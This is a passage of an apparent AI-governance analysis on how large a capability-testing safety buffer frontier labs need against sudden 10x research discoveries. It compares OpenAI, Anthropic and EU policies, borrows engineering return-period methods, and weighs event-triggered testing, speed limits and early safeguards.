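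OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets rules for three stages of development (research, use by staff and release), and a model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. This precaution doesn't depend on a forecast of the model's ability, so an unexpected 10x gain would first appear inside the sandbox.

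The weak point is that a model can improve a great deal between reviews during the research stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed an additional check in September, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reasoning training uses such runs, so this check would come at the right point for a discovery in reasoning training.

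### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a buffer. Companies that sign it must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that work less well than expected. Signatories also choose trigger points for lighter tests during development, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of the project.

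The code does not specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. A company that sized its margin to average progress could probably argue that it complied. A regulator could close this gap by asking how large a jump the margin would absorb and how often the company expects a larger one.

### Wind loads and return periods

Structural engineers routinely answer that question for wind, because a building has to withstand the worst storms of its lifetime as well as the winds of an ordinary year. The American standard for building loads, ASCE 7, sets a return period for each type of building, which is the average time between winds stronger than the building is designed for.

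| Type of building | Return period | Chance of a stronger wind in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Barns and others that pose little risk to life | 300 years | 15% |
| Ordinary houses and offices | 700 years | 7% |
| Buildings where large crowds gather | 1,700 years | 3% |
| Hospitals and fire stations | 3,000 years | 2% |

To find the design wind, engineers take the strongest gusts recorded at weather stations over several decades, fit a curve for extreme values and extend it. For places without hurricanes, they can use a simple formula:

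V_T = V_50 × (0.36 + 0.1 ln 12T)

V_T is the wind speed with a return period of T years. V_700 comes out 26% higher than V_50, and since the force of wind grows with the square of its speed, the building has to carry about 60% more load. Any one place on a hurricane coast gets too few direct hits to estimate these speeds from records, so engineers simulate many thousands of years of storms.

An AI developer could size a safety buffer the way an engineer sets a design load, by first deciding how rare a failure has to be and then finding the load that corresponds to that rarity, without using the average year. The developer could also match the return period to the harm, with a longer one for an ability that could help cause a pandemic than for one that could help with ordinary fraud.

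The developer can't be as confident in the result as the engineer. Although no weather station has 700 years of data, engineers have decades of measurements from hundreds of stations, and physical laws limit the strength of storms. AI research has produced perhaps three large discoveries in 13 years. The rate of discovery may also be changing as AI systems do more of the research, whereas engineers can usually treat the wind climate as fairly stable. Engineers also find out when their standards are too low, because every severe storm tests thousands of buildings.

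The developer does have one advantage. Nobody can postpone a storm, but a laboratory can wait before using a discovery.

### Sizing the buffer to a chosen risk

In the breach model, designing for a return period means choosing an acceptable chance of a breach and finding the buffer that achieves it. A 1% chance in each six-month window is about one breach every 50 years. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier examples: growth averages 9x a year, large discoveries supply the same share of that growth in each column, and every window starts with a model just below the alarm level.

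| Accepted chance per window | About once in | Buffer if every discovery is 10x | Buffer with a Pareto exponent of 2 | Buffer with a Pareto exponent of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 2.4x | 7x | 6x |
| 5% | 10 years | 24x | 10x | 13x |
| 1% | 50 years | 24x | 30x | 83x |
| 0.1% | 500 years | 240x | 130x | 1,100x |

A buffer sized to average growth would be only 3x in every row. At an accepted risk of 1%, the required buffer ranges from 24x to 83x, depending on an assumption about discovery sizes that nobody can check. At 0.1%, it ranges from 130x to 1,100x.

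The unknown rate of discoveries adds to the uncertainty. With an exponent of 1, the buffer needed for a given risk is roughly proportional to that rate. Given three discoveries in 13 years, the highest plausible rate is 14 times the lowest, so the required buffer is uncertain by about the same factor.

When discoveries are all the same size, the required buffer changes in steps. A developer that accepts a 10% risk needs a buffer of only 2.4x, because the chance of a discovery is below 10%, while one that accepts 9% needs 24x. Raising the risk target slightly, perhaps to get past an alarm, could therefore remove nearly all of the protection. Regulators would have to set the target before a developer knew which buffer it implied.

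Even so, the method is useful because it makes the developer state its assumptions. A figure of 6x alone doesn't show whether the developer expects a breach every five years or every five hundred years.

### A separate allowance for jumps

A developer could also set a separate allowance for each source of progress and track each one. Suppose it wants to cover 2.4x of steady growth between tests, one 10x discovery, and a 2x gain from better prompting and tools. Gains multiply, so it needs a buffer of 2.4 × 10 × 2 = 48x. If it tested every three months, the allowance for steady growth would shrink to about 1.55x and the total to 31x, but the allowance for a discovery would stay at 10x.

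Keeping separate allowances for steady growth and for jumps guards against a gradual loss of protection. A developer with a single 24x buffer might notice, after a few quiet years, that it hardly ever uses the margin, and begin testing once a year instead of twice. Steady growth of 5.7x between tests would fit easily within the buffer, but it would leave only 4.2x for a jump, so a 10x discovery would cause a breach. With separate allowances, the developer would see that it was using its jump allowance for ordinary growth.

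The jump allowance goes unused in about nine windows out of ten, which makes it an obvious thing to cut when a deadline is close. Making it large enough for the next discovery also requires the same guess about sizes as before. A developer would need a rule for what to do after a discovery uses up the allowance. If the developer resumes training at full speed without finishing its safeguards, it has no protection against a second discovery.

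### The price of a wide buffer

Wide buffers cause early alarms. With average growth of 9x a year, a 24x buffer sets off the alarm 17 months before the threshold, compared with 10 months for a 6x buffer. If no large discovery comes, the 24x buffer sets it off 22 months before. Staff who see almost two years pass without danger after an alarm may start treating it as a false one.

The tests may also become less informative. To give a warning that far ahead, testers have to use tasks much easier than the dangerous activity, and success on an easy task may be weak evidence of when a model will manage the hard one.

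A second drawback is delay. A developer whose safeguards were not ready would have to stop about seven and a half months earlier with a 24x buffer than with a 6x one. Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and the wider buffer could cause a delay more than five times as long. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that chief executive Dario Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

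This creates pressure to abandon the rule. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore no longer promises to follow its strictest recommendations regardless of what competitors do. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post about the change, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise them.

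*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, takes a similar view with more reservations. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By this argument, a 1,100x buffer that a developer drops at the first alarm is worth less than a 6x buffer that it respects. That is a good reason to look for protection that burdens developers less, though it doesn't make the 6x buffer adequate.

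A rule shared among developers would let one of them stop at an early alarm without falling behind the others that had signed up. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, although Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

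### Testing when a new method appears

A developer can avoid much of this burden by responding to discoveries as they occur. Under event-triggered testing, if a new method's multiplier in its researchers' small experiments exceeded a limit such as 2x, the developer would have to run its capability tests again before using the method in a full-sized model.

The limit has to apply to the running total as well as to single methods. Eight of the 1.2x gains that Amodei calls frequent multiply to 4.3x, though none reaches 2x alone. Without a running total, researchers could also avoid a test by dividing a large improvement into several small ones. The limit should also cover methods borrowed from other laboratories, since most of the important ones come from elsewhere.

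However, a developer can only test a model that has been trained, and a 10x gain measured in small experiments doesn't show what a full-sized model will be able to do. The developer therefore has to introduce the method at reduced scale. If the gain is 10x, a model trained with a tenth of the previous model's compute should be about as capable as that model. The developer can test this smaller model, check the forecast, and then scale up in steps small enough for its buffer to cover.

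Training the small model takes about a tenth of the compute used for the previous large run, plus the time for another round of tests. The small model also protects against errors in the measured multiplier. With a 6x buffer and a previous model just below the alarm level, the first new model would cross the threshold only if the true gain were more than six times the estimate. If a method's advantage grew as steeply as the transformer's, it would increase by a further 2.4x between experiments at 1% of the old run's compute and a model trained with 10%. The buffer would cover that error, and tests on the small model would reveal it before the next step.

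This approach works less well when a dangerous ability improves much more than average performance. A method that brought a 10x gain overall and a 100x gain in breaking into computer systems could push even the small model over the threshold. Post-training methods are harder to introduce gradually because a developer can apply them directly to its largest finished model. The developer could still try them on a smaller model first, then pause several times while training the large one to test it.

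Developers would also need a common measurement if the trigger became an industry standard. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which is equivalent to the pretraining loss, as a metric that companies could compare and use in shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, started by publishing some of the company's own figures. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

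A rule could require tests each time the loss fell by a set amount. Developers can read the loss throughout a training run, so a better training method would automatically bring the next test forward. One commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing development, but thought it much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

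Perplexity would miss gains like those from reasoning training, so a rule based on it would need a second trigger for post-training. The rule would still cover advances in pretraining, which is important because Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental ones could come as soon as 2027. He expects AI-driven research to cause them, Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Shorter windows and speed limits

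Testing more often reduces the growth that the buffer has to cover between tests, which leaves more of it for a jump. In the example with a Pareto exponent of 1 and a 6x buffer, testing every three months instead of every six lowers the annual chance of a breach from about 20% to 13%. With continuous testing, steady growth would use up none of the buffer, but a third of discoveries would still exceed 6x, so the risk would stay near 9% a year.

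Frequent testing can also lead to rushed work. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because its teams wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities, and it then lengthened the interval between rounds to avoid rushing them. A hurried test that misses a dangerous ability may do more harm than a longer gap between tests. A developer could run quick automated tests every month and save the thorough ones for new methods and surprising results.

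Slowing development also allows more testing within the same amount of growth. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a laboratory work out how fast it could safely improve its models and commit to going no faster. If the limit were 3x between tests, a laboratory that found a 10x method would have to use it in stages, as it would when introducing the method at small scale. Forethought makes an exception for a laboratory that would otherwise fall behind a clearly less cautious competitor, and this exception would apply if such a competitor made a large discovery.

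Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to improve its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait gives evaluators some time with a surprising model before it can speed up work on the next one, but it does nothing about the jump that produced the surprising model.

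### Safeguards before the alarm

A developer that has already built the safeguards for the next level can handle a jump in capability that no test predicted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its level-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model might need them, although it had not established that the model did.

OpenAI first said that its model Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, the point at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. After gathering more evidence, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The early assessment let OpenAI start preparing before it was certain.

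Adding safeguards early has drawbacks, since filters block some legitimate users and tighter security slows down researchers. Developers may also not know how to build the safeguards the next level requires, and then the remaining option is to hold the model back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't help if the danger comes from using the model inside the company or from theft of its weights.

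A very large jump can also carry a model past two thresholds at once. Safeguards built only one level ahead would then be too weak, so early preparation works best alongside a rule that divides large gains into smaller steps.

### A 10x discovery under two of the options

In the earlier example of a 10x discovery once every five years on average, a 6x buffer has a 9.5% chance of being breached in each six-month window. A developer that accepts at most a 1% risk needs a 24x buffer, which cuts the chance to 0.5%.

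With event-triggered testing, the developer can keep the 6x buffer. Suppose its best model is just below the alarm level when researchers measure the 10x gain. They train a model with a tenth of the old compute, test it and find it about as capable as the old one. They then triple the compute. The next test triggers the alarm, with the model at three times the alarm level and 2x of the buffer left. The developer stops to finish its safeguards, which avoids the sudden increase that would have caused the breach.

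The result depends on how often the developer recognises a large discovery in time.

| Approach | Buffer | Chance of a breach per window | Alarm before the threshold, at average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tests only | 6x | 9.5% | 10 months |
| Scheduled tests, buffer sized to a 1% risk | 24x | 0.5% | 17 months |
| Event-triggered tests that catch half of discoveries | 6x | 4.9% | 10 months |
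| Event-triggered tests that catch 90% | 6x | 1.0% | 10 months |
| Wide buffer and event-triggered tests that catch 90% | 24x | 0.005% | 17 months |

Used alone, event-triggered testing would have to catch about 95% of large discoveries to match the 24x buffer. Nobody knows whether a laboratory could do that, since it would depend on researchers reporting honestly and on experiments revealing the full gain.

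Event-triggered testing has a larger advantage when the sizes of discoveries vary. With a Pareto exponent of 1, catching 90% of discoveries lowers the risk with a 6x buffer to 1.1%, while scheduled tests alone would need a buffer of nearly 80x to do as well. This is because a wider buffer protects only against discoveries up to a certain size, whereas a developer that notices a 100x gain can divide it into steps just as it would a 10x gain.
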